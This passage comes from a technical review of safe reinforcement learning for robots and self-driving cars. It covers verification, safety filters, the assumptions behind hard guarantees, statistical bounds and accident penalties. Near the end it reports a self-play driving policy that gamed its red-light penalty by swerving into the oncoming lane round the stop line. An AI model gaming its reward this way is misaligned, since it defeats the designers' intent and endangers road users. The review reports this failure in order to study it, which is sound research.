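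*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies neural network policies for a wheeled robot that must reach a goal among obstacles. The robot's sensors may be wrong by up to a known amount. For a given state, the verification program passes the whole range of possible sensor readings through the network and calculates a region that is certain to contain every action the network could choose. The state counts as verified if the whole region stays within set safety margins. The policy's score is the share of tested states that pass.

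He and colleagues trained their own policy with a limit on CVaR and compared it with six others. It reached the goal in 98.3% of runs and collided in 1.7%, and 99.1% of its states passed verification, the highest share of any policy. Another method, RCPO, had a lower average cost (1.17 against 1.52), but only 97.4% of its states passed. They conclude that verification can find risks that average cost does not show. They also ran their policy successfully on a physical robot.

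Their own results show that this is far from a hard guarantee. TD3, a standard algorithm trained without any safety constraint, had the second-highest share of verified states, at 98.4%, but collided in 15% of runs. The check covers one action at a time and doesn't show that a verified state leads to another verified state, so it can't be used to prove by induction that a whole run is safe. Also, if 99.1% of states pass, a drive through 200 states would include about two that don't.

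A proof about the whole drive would have to combine the network with a model of how the robot moves and cover every possible path. Filters also need a model, but only have to check the actions the policy proposes.

### What filtering does to performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not make the finished policy worse, contrary to what researchers have long suspected. A perfect filter uses the largest safe set, blocks every action that could leave it and changes nothing else. It leaves every safe policy unaltered, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. No filtered policy can do better, because all of them are safe. The best filtered policy therefore achieves the same reward as the best safe policy, and an algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it.

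This is consistent with the trouble that Markgraf and colleagues found. Both groups prove results about the best policy that exists, while action aliasing affects whether a particular algorithm finds it. The theorem also doesn't compare safe policies with unsafe ones. If the fastest way through an intersection sometimes ends in a crash, any filter that prevents the crash will make the crossing slower. That is probably part of why Bouton's filtered car took about 50% longer than the unfiltered one when the only hazard was another car.

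A filter with too small a safe set has a bigger drawback than this, as the review's experiments with the delivery drone show. In these experiments, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With no risk allowed, the drone flew all the way round a building and earned a lower final reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. It also learned faster and earned a higher reward than a drone with no shield.

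In a second experiment, the drone had to avoid another drone, and the shield was designed on the assumption that the other drone was trying to hit it. This shield gave an absolute guarantee without hurting performance. The shielded learner had no collisions and converged in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hardest part of the task. Könighofer and colleagues caution that a shield can also hurt performance, since a learner that never encounters unsafe states may learn its task less well.

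Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it followed a circle at speed inside a square wall. They compared filtered learning with CPO and with soft actor-critic, where a violation ended the episode. Filtered learning matched or exceeded the final reward of both baselines. On the circle task, where maximizing reward leads the car towards the wall, the better of their two filters also made learning much faster.

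Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, because nobody can compute the largest safe set for a system with more than 40 observed values. One filter relied on a neural network's estimate of V and had some violations, though fewer than the baselines. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely in the simulation. It had no violations in any of five runs on either task, even though its fallback was also a neural network.

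## What a hard guarantee assumes

A hard guarantee is a conditional statement, and its proof provides no evidence that the assumptions are true. When one of them is false, a car can crash even though its filter works exactly as its designers intended. The proof for the car approaching an obstacle, in the previous section, has five:

| Assumption about | In the braking example | One way it can be false |
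|---|---|---|
| The machine | The brakes deliver 5 m/s² | The road is wet |
| The sensed state | The obstacle is 31 metres away | The sensor reads 3 metres too far |
| The behaviour of others | The obstacle stays where it is | It is a van that rolls backwards |
| The definition of failure | Hitting the obstacle is the only failure | A car behind runs into the braking car |
| The software | The program computes v²/10 correctly and in time | A bug or a rounding error |

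Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) write in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* that a policy that performs perfectly in a simulator may fail on the road because of subtle differences in vehicle dynamics, sensor noise and the behaviour of other road users. The first three rows of the table list these differences.

### Two crashes with a working filter

Suppose the road is wet and full braking yields only 4 m/s². The filter still calculates with 5 m/s², so at 31 metres and 15 m/s it lets the car coast for half a second. The car is then 23.5 metres from the obstacle, but on this road it needs 15²/(2 × 4) = 28.1 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from there, it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 4 × 23.5) = √37, or about 6 m/s. If it had braked fully from the start, it would have stopped with almost 3 metres to spare.

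The filter can detect this error, but too late to act on it, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. After half a second of full braking, the car is doing 13 m/s instead of the predicted 12.5, and the obstacle is 16.5 metres away. By the filter's formula, the car needs 13²/10 = 16.9 metres to stop, so it has left the safe set, which the proof rules out.

Suppose the brakes work as assumed, but the obstacle is 28 metres away when the sensor reports 31. The filter again allows the car to coast. The true gap is then 20.5 metres, but the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 20.5) = √20, or about 4.5 m/s. If the sensor error stays at 3 metres, every reading matches the filter's prediction until the impact, when the sensor still shows 3 metres of free road. Checking predictions against measurements would therefore reveal the wet road but not this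 error. Detecting it requires a second, independent sensor. If both assumptions fail at once, the impact speed is about 7.8 m/s.

A small movement of the obstacle has a similar effect. If a van rolls towards the car at 1 m/s, the same manoeuvre ends in a collision at a closing speed of about 5 m/s, even with good brakes and a perfect sensor.

### Errors in the checking software

The check is itself a program, often a complicated one. A filter or certificate that contains a neural network needs a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests such verifiers on 26 networks trained to give wrong answers on 206 inputs chosen in advance. The training also made these inputs hard for the usual search methods to find. A correct verifier never certifies a range that contains one of them. The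 test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

Before this test, developers mostly compared verifiers with each other, which works badly on hard cases that only one verifier can solve. In a 2023 competition, a problem with an external solver it used made Marabou wrongly appear to verify every case of one benchmark.

Proofs usually concern a network that computes with exact numbers, while the chip in a car rounds every result, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. Even if the verifier has no bugs, its proof may therefore not cover the program that runs in the car. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and use them to make the verifier give false guarantees. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These networks were deliberately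 designed to exploit rounding, which a car's network would not be, so the experiment doesn't measure how often rounding invalidates a proof in practice.

### From a conditional to a failure rate

Passengers and regulators want to know how often a car will crash, and a conditional statement doesn't answer that. But if the proof is correct, the stated failure can occur only when at least one assumption is false. Therefore

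P(failure) ≤ P(assumption 1 is false) + P(assumption 2 is false) + …

Suppose the brakes fall short of the assumed value at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour of driving, the sensor error exceeds its limit at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the software fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Together, these rates add up to 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one broken assumption in about 90,000 hours. Even a rigorous proof could not support a stronger guarantee than that with these figures. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, an assumption would fail about every three months.

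The sum is an upper limit on the crash rate. A wet road causes a crash only if the car needs its full braking power at that moment, so the actual rate may be much lower. The limit holds even if the assumptions don't fail independently. Heavy rain can weaken the brakes and block the sensor's view in the same hour, and the sum then counts that hour twice, which makes the limit looser.

Brake shortfalls make up most of the total. Halving their rate would lower the total from 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.61 × 10⁻⁵, while perfect software would lower it only to 1.10 × 10⁻⁵. The total leaves out failures of unstated assumptions and crashes outside the definition of failure, such as being hit from behind.

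### What the proof still buys

If a proof rules out a certain kind of crash, that crash can happen only if one of the proof's assumptions is false. Engineers can test each assumption separately, for example by measuring braking on wet asphalt and comparing sensed distances with surveyed ones. A measurement that falls short of an assumption is evidence against it, even if no crash follows. Without a proof, a crash could come from any situation that the policy network handles badly, and testers would have to keep driving until they found it.

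One example from ordinary software is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware) with a correctness proof. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted, including about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as specified. Someone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine these items instead of many thousands of lines of code. The developers consider the assumptions much more likely to cause problems than the proof itself.

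For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several servers, all with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. They found none in the proved protocols. One system assumed a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In another, a bug in the verification tool could make the tool accept incorrect programs.

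Mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs, so the proofs had removed a real class of errors. The remaining bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary. Fonseca and colleagues then wrote tests of the assumptions, and these automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and none had to handle physical conditions such as wet roads, but the sum predicts this pattern.

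Engineers can also monitor assumptions while the machine runs. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) call it unrealistic to expect that anyone will ever verify every part of an autonomous system or write down every specification. They consider monitoring and safety architectures among the most plausible alternatives. In the wet-road example, a monitor that had detected weak braking at the previous junction could have switched the filter to a lower braking value before the car reached the obstacle.

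### Larger margins

The simplest way to handle a doubtful assumption is to replace it with a weaker one. If the designers of the braking filter assume only 4 m/s² of braking and allow for a sensor error of 3 metres, the car needs v²/8 + 3 metres. At 15 m/s that is 31.1 metres instead of 22.5. The car in the example would already be just outside this safe set, so the filter would have slowed it earlier and prevented both crashes.

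The required margin grows quickly when the filter must cover rarer conditions. On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the car needs 115.5 metres to stop from the same speed. With 31 metres of free road, a filter designed for ice limits the car to 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), while the original filter allows 17.6 m/s (63 km/h). A car that kept the ice margins all year would be nearly useless in a city. The alternative is to estimate the road's grip and adjust the margin, but the guarantee then assumes that the estimate is accurate, and that assumption has its own failure rate.

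### Disturbances with a known limit

A fixed margin lumps all errors together. A more precise approach models a limited disturbance at every step, such as a loss of up to 1 m/s² of braking. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) defines a system as robustly safe if no sequence of permitted disturbances can take it from a starting state to an unsafe one.

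There are infinitely many such sequences, but some systems have a structure that reduces how many must be checked. In a monotone system, larger states and inputs never lead to smaller states at the next step. The braking car is monotone because being further forward, going faster or braking less can never leave it further back or slower a moment later. So if the car is safe with the weakest permitted braking at every step, it is safe with every other sequence. A car that can also swerve has no such simple order, because more steering can make it either safer or less safe. Alavi and colleagues regard the restriction to monotone systems as mild, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one.

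For other systems, worst-case limits can produce uselessly large sets of possible states. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own statistical method with one that keeps every model consistent with the recorded data and a given limit on the noise. They simulated a system with five state variables and gave the worst-case method the true limit. After five steps, its sets had 2.6 times the volume of the statistical method's sets with one type of noise and 47 million times the volume with another. The larger figure corresponds to about 34 times the width in each of the five dimensions. A filter that had to keep such a set clear of obstacles would block almost every action.

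The worst-case sets cover every noise sequence within a limit that the designer picks, while the statistical sets have to cover only 95% of runs. If the noise follows a bell curve, it has no largest value, so it will sometimes exceed any limit the designer picks.

### Statistical bounds on model error

Huang and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's past errors into a limit on its future errors without assuming a particular distribution. It works in four steps:

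1. Fit a model of the machine to recorded runs.
2. Let the model predict a separate set of calibration runs, and note the largest error in each, measured in standard deviations.
3. Pick one of the highest of these errors as a threshold.
4. Compute which states the model can reach, and enlarge that set by the threshold.

With confidence 1 − δ, a new run under the same conditions then stays inside the enlarged sets at every step with probability at least 1 − α. Setting α and δ to 0.05 requires at least 59 calibration runs, because if more than 5% of all runs had errors above some level, the chance of seeing 59 runs in a row below it would be under 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Lowering α to 1 in 100,000, with δ unchanged, raises the requirement to about 300,000 runs.

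The confidence level matters because the designer calibrates only once. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 95% coverage on average over possible calibration sets. When Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times with 100 runs each, the ordinary threshold covered less than 95% of new runs in 44.2% of the repetitions, compared with 3.7% for their stricter version.

"Under the same conditions" is a serious restriction in reinforcement learning, because every update changes the policy and therefore the states the machine visits. One test used random starting states and inputs for calibration, then moved the start to the corners of the permitted region and used the inputs that pushed the system furthest from its usual path. The table shows the share of runs that stayed inside the sets throughout. The two comparison methods calibrate on states instead of prediction errors.

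| What the method calibrates | Same conditions | New starts and inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | 100% | 100% |
| States, with a model | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| States, without a model | 97.7% | 11.3% |

Prediction errors change less under a new controller because they come from noise, which the controller doesn't affect, and from flaws in the model, which were small here. However, the resulting sets have about six times the volume of the alternatives. The theorem also doesn't fully cover the new conditions. Extending it to any controller requires a limit on the model's flaws, and Huang and colleagues leave the question of how to get that limit from data to future work. The noise must also stay the same, which rules out a sudden change from dry road to ice.

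Another of their theorems explicitly sums the chances that an assumption fails. With noisy sensors, the guaranteed coverage is 1 − α − (N + 1)α_v, where N is the number of steps and α_v is the chance that the sensor noise exceeds its assumed limit at any one time. For sensor noise to lower the coverage by no more than one percentage point over a 6,000-step drive, it must exceed its limit at no more than about one step in 600,000.

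Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, build such bounds into reinforcement learning. They train the policy together with a model of the machine and a network that estimates the model's errors. The training favours policies whose predicted paths stay clear of unsafe states even after the errors have widened them. Afterwards they calibrate the errors on 1,000 runs and check the widened paths from N = 2,000 new starting states. The probability of a safe run is then at least

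(share of starts that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α)(1 − δ)

With the paper's settings of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure is at most (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.83, even if every start passes, so the proof leaves room for failure in about 17% of runs. The proof also requires the error limit to hold with 90% probability from every starting state, while ordinary conformal prediction supports this only on average. Adding up the chances of failure instead would require only the average and give almost the same figure.

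The guarantees cover short periods. When balancing a pole on a cart, the policy of Ma and colleagues was guaranteed a high probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five existing methods had a useful guarantee beyond one second. Measured safety was much better than guaranteed, with very few violations over far longer runs.

Two existing methods kept a simulated drone provably safe as well as the new one did, but only because the drone had learned to stay in place. The new method earned much more reward. However, it assumes perfect knowledge of the current state, so it would not protect a car whose sensor overestimates distances by 3 metres.

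A set that contains 99% of runs may also miss exactly the states that matter, if they are rare and lie far from the others. A designer might instead ask for a set that comes within a distance r of every reachable state. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that the number of random samples this takes grows in proportion to

(e^(LT)/r)ⁿ

where n is the number of state variables, T the time horizon and L a limit on how fast neighbouring paths can move apart. With six variables, halving r takes 64 times as many samples. If L is 1 per second, looking one second further ahead takes about 400 times as many. In the worst case, no method that relies on independent random samples can avoid this growth. Choosing the samples cleverly improved accuracy in their experiments, but the task still became much harder as variables were added.

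### Proved and tested barrier functions

Barrier functions also fall into two kinds, those whose conditions are checked only at sampled states and those whose conditions are checked at all states. Researchers often train a neural network as the barrier function h. Training penalises the network at sampled states where h breaks the barrier conditions, either because h isn't negative in a failure state or because no available action keeps h from falling too fast.

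A network can pass every test and still violate the conditions in some states. If the conditions fail in one millionth of the state space, a million random tests will miss the fault 37% of the time. The machine may still visit those states often. A policy that earns more reward near the edge of the safe set will spend time there, where a small error in h matters most.

To prove a candidate valid, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions (triangles, if there are two variables). It calculates upper and lower limits in each region for the network's value, its slope and the machine's dynamics. If the limits show that the conditions hold, the region passes. If they show a violation, the candidate is invalid, and the violation can be used in training as a counterexample.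 If the limits are too loose to show either, the program splits the region and recalculates them.

The method verified a network with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.7 seconds, while an established solver took more than ten minutes. The hardest of the six test problems required 36 minutes and about three million regions. All six are small systems with known equations. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) proposes to carry such ranges of states through training, which would remove the need for separate verification.

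Monotone systems allow proofs on a much larger scale. Alavi and colleagues show that if such a system is safe, and every state "larger" than an unsafe state is also unsafe, then a monotone barrier function exists. The verifier then needs to check only the boundaries of finitely many cells instead of the whole state space. Under mild conditions on how the cells divide the space, the number of simulator runs grows only linearly with the number of state variables. They obtained valid learned certificates for a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, where earlier methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

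If the training procedure finishes successfully, these certificates hold at every state, including untested ones. Nobody needs to know the system's equations, but the simulator must reproduce its behaviour. If the simulated brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² and the real ones at 4 m/s², the certificate is valid only for the simulated car.

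## Can rewards alone make accidents rare enough?

Designers who doubt the assumptions behind a hard guarantee could instead leave every driving decision to the policy and try to make accidents as rare as required by training it in simulation with a large penalty for accidents. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that this fails because serious accidents are too rare to learn from. All three worked at Mobileye, which builds driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

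### The variance argument

Their example is a car that learns to overtake. An episode without an accident returns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car overtakes and how smoothly. An episode with an accident returns −r, so r in this section is the size of the accident penalty. Each episode has an accident with probability p.

As with the tight gap at the intersection, training favors risky driving whenever the added reward exceeds the expected accident penalty, p × r, where p is the probability of an accident per episode and r is the penalty for one. If risky driving adds 0.1 per episode and one episode in a million ends in an accident, the penalty has to exceed 100,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that r must be far greater than 1/p. They want p to be about 10⁻⁹, which requires a penalty of, say, 10¹⁰.

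Such a penalty makes the returns extremely noisy. If R is the return of an episode, then

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, the first term is 10¹¹ and the second is only 121. The standard deviation is about 316,000, while the returns of accident-free episodes differ by at most 2. Policy gradient methods such as PPO use sampled returns to estimate which changes to the policy would raise the average return. Averaging over n episodes divides the standard deviation by √n, so measuring the average return to within 0.1 would take about 10¹³ episodes. Engineers usually reduce this kind of variance by subtracting a baseline, a prediction of the return, from each sample, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

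At an accident probability of p = 10⁻⁹ per episode, a learner has one accident per billion episodes on average. If it updates its policy after every 100,000 episodes, about 9,999 of every 10,000 updates use data with no accidents, and in that data risky driving appears to carry no penalty.

The learner is limited mainly by the number of accidents in its data, rather than by the size of the penalty. Dividing every reward by 10¹⁰ would shrink the variance to almost nothing, but it wouldn't make learning easier, because the rewards for overtaking would shrink too. An estimate of the accident probability p from n episodes has a relative error of about 1/√(pn), whatever the penalty. Getting within 10% takes about 100 accidents, which means about 10¹¹ episodes when p is 10⁻⁹.

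If some policy never crashes, the penalty only has to be r = 2/p, not far greater than 1/p. Accident-free returns span 2 points, so this penalty makes that policy better than any policy that crashes with probability p or more. The variance is then about 4 × 10⁹, which is still far too high for simple sampling.

### A learned driver with an unlearned planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to take accidents out of the learning problem by splitting the policy into a learned part and a trajectory planner that involves no learning. The learned part observes the traffic and outputs what they call Desires: a target speed, a position in or between lanes, and a label for every other car (give way to it, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it). The planner converts the Desires into penalties and, among the paths that satisfy a set of hard constraints, searches for the one with the lowest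 total penalty. A "give way" label, for example, adds a penalty unless the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle. The constraints forbid the car to leave the road or to be close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time.

If the planner blocks every accident, the learner only has to handle comfort and negotiation, and rewards between −1 and 1 are enough for that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce the remaining noise by breaking each decision into smaller ones, such as whether to change lanes and then whether to push in or wait. The learner can judge some of these choices over 20 to 30 time steps instead of 250.

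Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the design on a double merge, where cars arrive from two roads and some on each side have to cross to the other. The learner first imitated human drivers, then improved by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where two groups of cars took turns learning against each other for ten rounds. The researchers call this a demonstration because the software and data were proprietary. They don't report a collision rate, a success rate or a comparison with other methods, so the test provides no evidence that the design is safer than a policy trained by reward alone.

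The planner also doesn't provide a hard guarantee, because it checks a path only one second long and doesn't require the path to end in a safe state. At about 16 m/s, the speed in the double merge, the path covers 16 metres, but a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 25.6 metres to stop. Its constraints also depend on predictions of where other cars will go. Mobileye's later rules, RSS, address both problems.

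### Making rare cases common

If the probability of an accident in each episode is p, a learner that meets dangerous situations at their natural rate needs 1/p episodes, on average, to experience one accident. In a simulator, however, the designers decide how often each hazard appears. Importance sampling is the standard technique for changing these rates without distorting the results. It makes a rare event frequent, then weights each outcome to correct for the change.

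Suppose a cyclist comes out from behind a van in one episode in a million, and the car hits one such cyclist in a thousand. The accident probability is then 10⁻⁹ per episode. If every simulated episode includes the cyclist, an accident happens about once in 1,000 episodes. Multiplying that measured rate by one millionth gives the true probability. Collecting 100 accidents then takes about 100,000 episodes instead of 10¹¹.

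*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) uses the technique to measure how often a trained policy fails. It learns to alter the environment's transitions so that failures occur often in simulation. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) applies similar reasoning to training. It assumes that ordinary driving adds noise to the policy gradient but contributes nothing to it on average. Under that assumption, using only the critical events gives the same gradient on average, with less variance.

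Importance sampling requires someone to know that hidden cyclists are a hazard and how often they appear. If we assume they appear once in a million episodes but they really appear once in 100,000, our estimate of the rate of accidents involving them is ten times too low. A hazard that nobody thought of gets no extra samples, and most likely it isn't in the simulator.

A reward that falls as the gap to another car shrinks lets the system learn from near misses as well as accidents. If there are 1,000 near misses for every accident, the system gets a signal once in a million episodes instead of once in a billion. But Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, doubt that near misses are a good guide to the accidents that matter most. They were discussing test drives, where companies count how often a human driver has to intervene,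 and they expect the relation between near-accidents and accidents to break down in difficult rare cases. For example, a car that keeps a generous distance from every vehicle it detects may have no near misses before it hits one it failed to detect.

### When a modest penalty is enough

In some systems the penalty doesn't have to grow with 1/p. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study systems without randomness, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They assume that such a system fails within a fixed number of steps T after leaving the largest safe set. They prove that some finite penalty then makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever it is avoidable and earn as much reward as any safe policy can. Any larger penalty also works.

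A penalty works if it outweighs everything the system can still earn on its way to failure. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their formula gives a sufficient penalty of

r* = [ (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + 1/γ ] / γ^T

The first term in the brackets is the most that a doomed system can collect before it fails, and the second is the most it can gain on the step that leaves the safe set. Dividing by γ^T offsets discounting, because the penalty may arrive T steps late. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, with γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 24.5 is enough if failure follows within two seconds (T = 20). If failure can take ten seconds (T = 100), the penalty must be about 177. Lowering γ to 0.9, which discounts future rewards much more heavily, raises the ten-second figure to about 420,000.

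Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. A robot that can drive off a shelf would be penalised for crossing the edge instead of for hitting the floor. The size of the penalty needed also depends on the reward design. Their simulated satellite could crash or drift out of radio range. When it earned reward only at its target orbit, any penalty above zero kept it safe. When it earned reward for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward on its way to failure.

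A penalty of 24.5 is enough, rather than the 10¹⁰ that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for, because the system has no randomness. Each decision either keeps it in the safe set or makes failure inevitable. When outcomes are random, an action that gains 0.1 and causes a crash once in a billion times is worthwhile unless the penalty exceeds 10⁸. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with disturbances, provided there is a set that the system can stay in whatever the disturbance, but they have not proved it.

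They also show that a penalty cannot enforce a risk limit above zero. The only suitable penalty makes the risky and safe actions equally good, so every mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the risk. The Lagrangian weight in the delivery example moved up and down around 40 for the same reason. An accident probability of 10⁻⁹ is a limit above zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

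The theorem describes the best policy, which a learner still has to find. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough for a neural network, whose estimates for safe and unsafe states affect each other.

### Self-play at scale

By 2025, simulators were fast enough to make a billion episodes affordable. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's simulator Gigaflow to train a driving policy by reinforcement learning (PPO), without human driving data. In self-play, the same policy controls every moving road user, up to 150 on one map, and learns from all their encounters. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine. It cost less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. A billion of the double-merge episodes used by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues,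 at about 25 seconds each, would total only about 800 years of driving.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made dangerous encounters common. Every simulated driver had its own random reward weights, so some ran red lights and a few drove against traffic. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. The training algorithm discarded the steps in which the chosen action made little difference to the expected return, about 80% of those recorded, which more than doubled the training speed.

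In a long simulated test, the policy averaged over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. But every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, with its settings adjusted to put safety first, while human drivers share the road with much worse drivers. The simulated vehicles also responded more predictably than in training. One incident in 17.5 years is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ incidents per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) set a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which the policy would meet only if no more than about one incident in 6,500 were fatal.

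The policy did less well among other kinds of traffic. In Waymax, a simulator built on recorded scenes from real roads, simple reactive rules drive the other cars along their recorded paths. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision. The scenes last between 8 and 14 seconds, so they total roughly 100 to 170 hours of driving, or one avoidable collision every 20 to 34 hours. These scenes are harder than average driving, and sensor errors or erratic rule-driven cars contributed to the five collisions. Neither this figure nor one incident in 17.5 years is an estimate of the policy's crash rate on real roads.

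In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, also using PPO. Their models were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the better one was trained on 57 years of driving. It collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow's policy. Sisask and colleagues consider their failure rates too high for real roads. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), also trained with reinforcement learning, crashed about once every 30 minutes.

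The penalties in the Tartu study were tiny compared with those in the 2016 argument. A collision at 50 km/h took at most 2.4 points from a car, about what it earned by reaching ten waypoints. For a car with a high collision penalty, a collision also ended the drive, so the car lost all further reward. Yet in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the better model hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. A driver in ordinary traffic probably gives up so little by avoiding a collision that even a small penalty makes avoiding it worthwhile.

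A penalty can't prevent a violation that the policy can commit without triggering it. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is represented by a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points for crossing it. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. A larger penalty would only have made this detour more attractive. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found this manoeuvre in about 16% of them.

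Self-play can also produce conventions that work only among copies of the same policy. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road met one on the main road. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, whereas a human driver there would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe such conventions as effective but alien, and add a little human driving data to correct them. *SPACeR* (2025) gives the learner extra reward for behaving like a model of human drivers. Both methods still use reinforcement learning, but they draw some of their guidance from human behaviour instead of a designer's list of rewards.

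Gigaflow's policy and the Tartu models receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers. A real car has to work them out from its sensors, and learning from images makes training computationally demanding again. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found direct reinforcement learning from simulated camera images prohibitively inefficient, because every step requires running and updating a large network. It instead uses a form of imitation called self-play DAgger, in which the policy drives and learns what a teacher would have done in the situations it encounters.

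### Training against known failures

Some researchers start from a trained model and concentrate on the cases it gets wrong. Much of this work uses NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded city scenes in which the model plans the next four seconds of driving. A plan scores zero if it leads to a collision, leaves the drivable area or departs from the intended direction.

In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) found that DiffusionDrive, a leading planner, scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes. Their own version scored zero in 340, a cut of 48%. DriveSafer learns from human driving, with added penalties for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to others and moving jerkily. It uses no reinforcement learning and doesn't train on the failed plans. When the model runs, a separate step generates variants of its plan with slightly different headings, speeds or lateral positions, scores them against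 the map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest. This arrangement resembles the 2016 split between a learned driver and an unlearned planner.

Most of the improvement came from keeping plans on the road. The number of scenes in which the plan left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the benchmark's collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. The map shows exactly where the road ends, but the positions of other road users four seconds ahead are only predictions. The final check also picks the safest available variant even if none is safe.

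In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own failures, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. They ran a 4-billion-parameter model on the training scenes and collected the plans that caused collisions or left the road. For each of these plans, they searched a bank of human trajectories for a similar path that would have been safe in that scene, and trained the model to produce a diagnosis and the corrected path. They then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, with two different rewards.

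| Training after the corrections | Collision score | Time-to-collision score | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on the overall score | 98.2 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on a layered reward | 98.7 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

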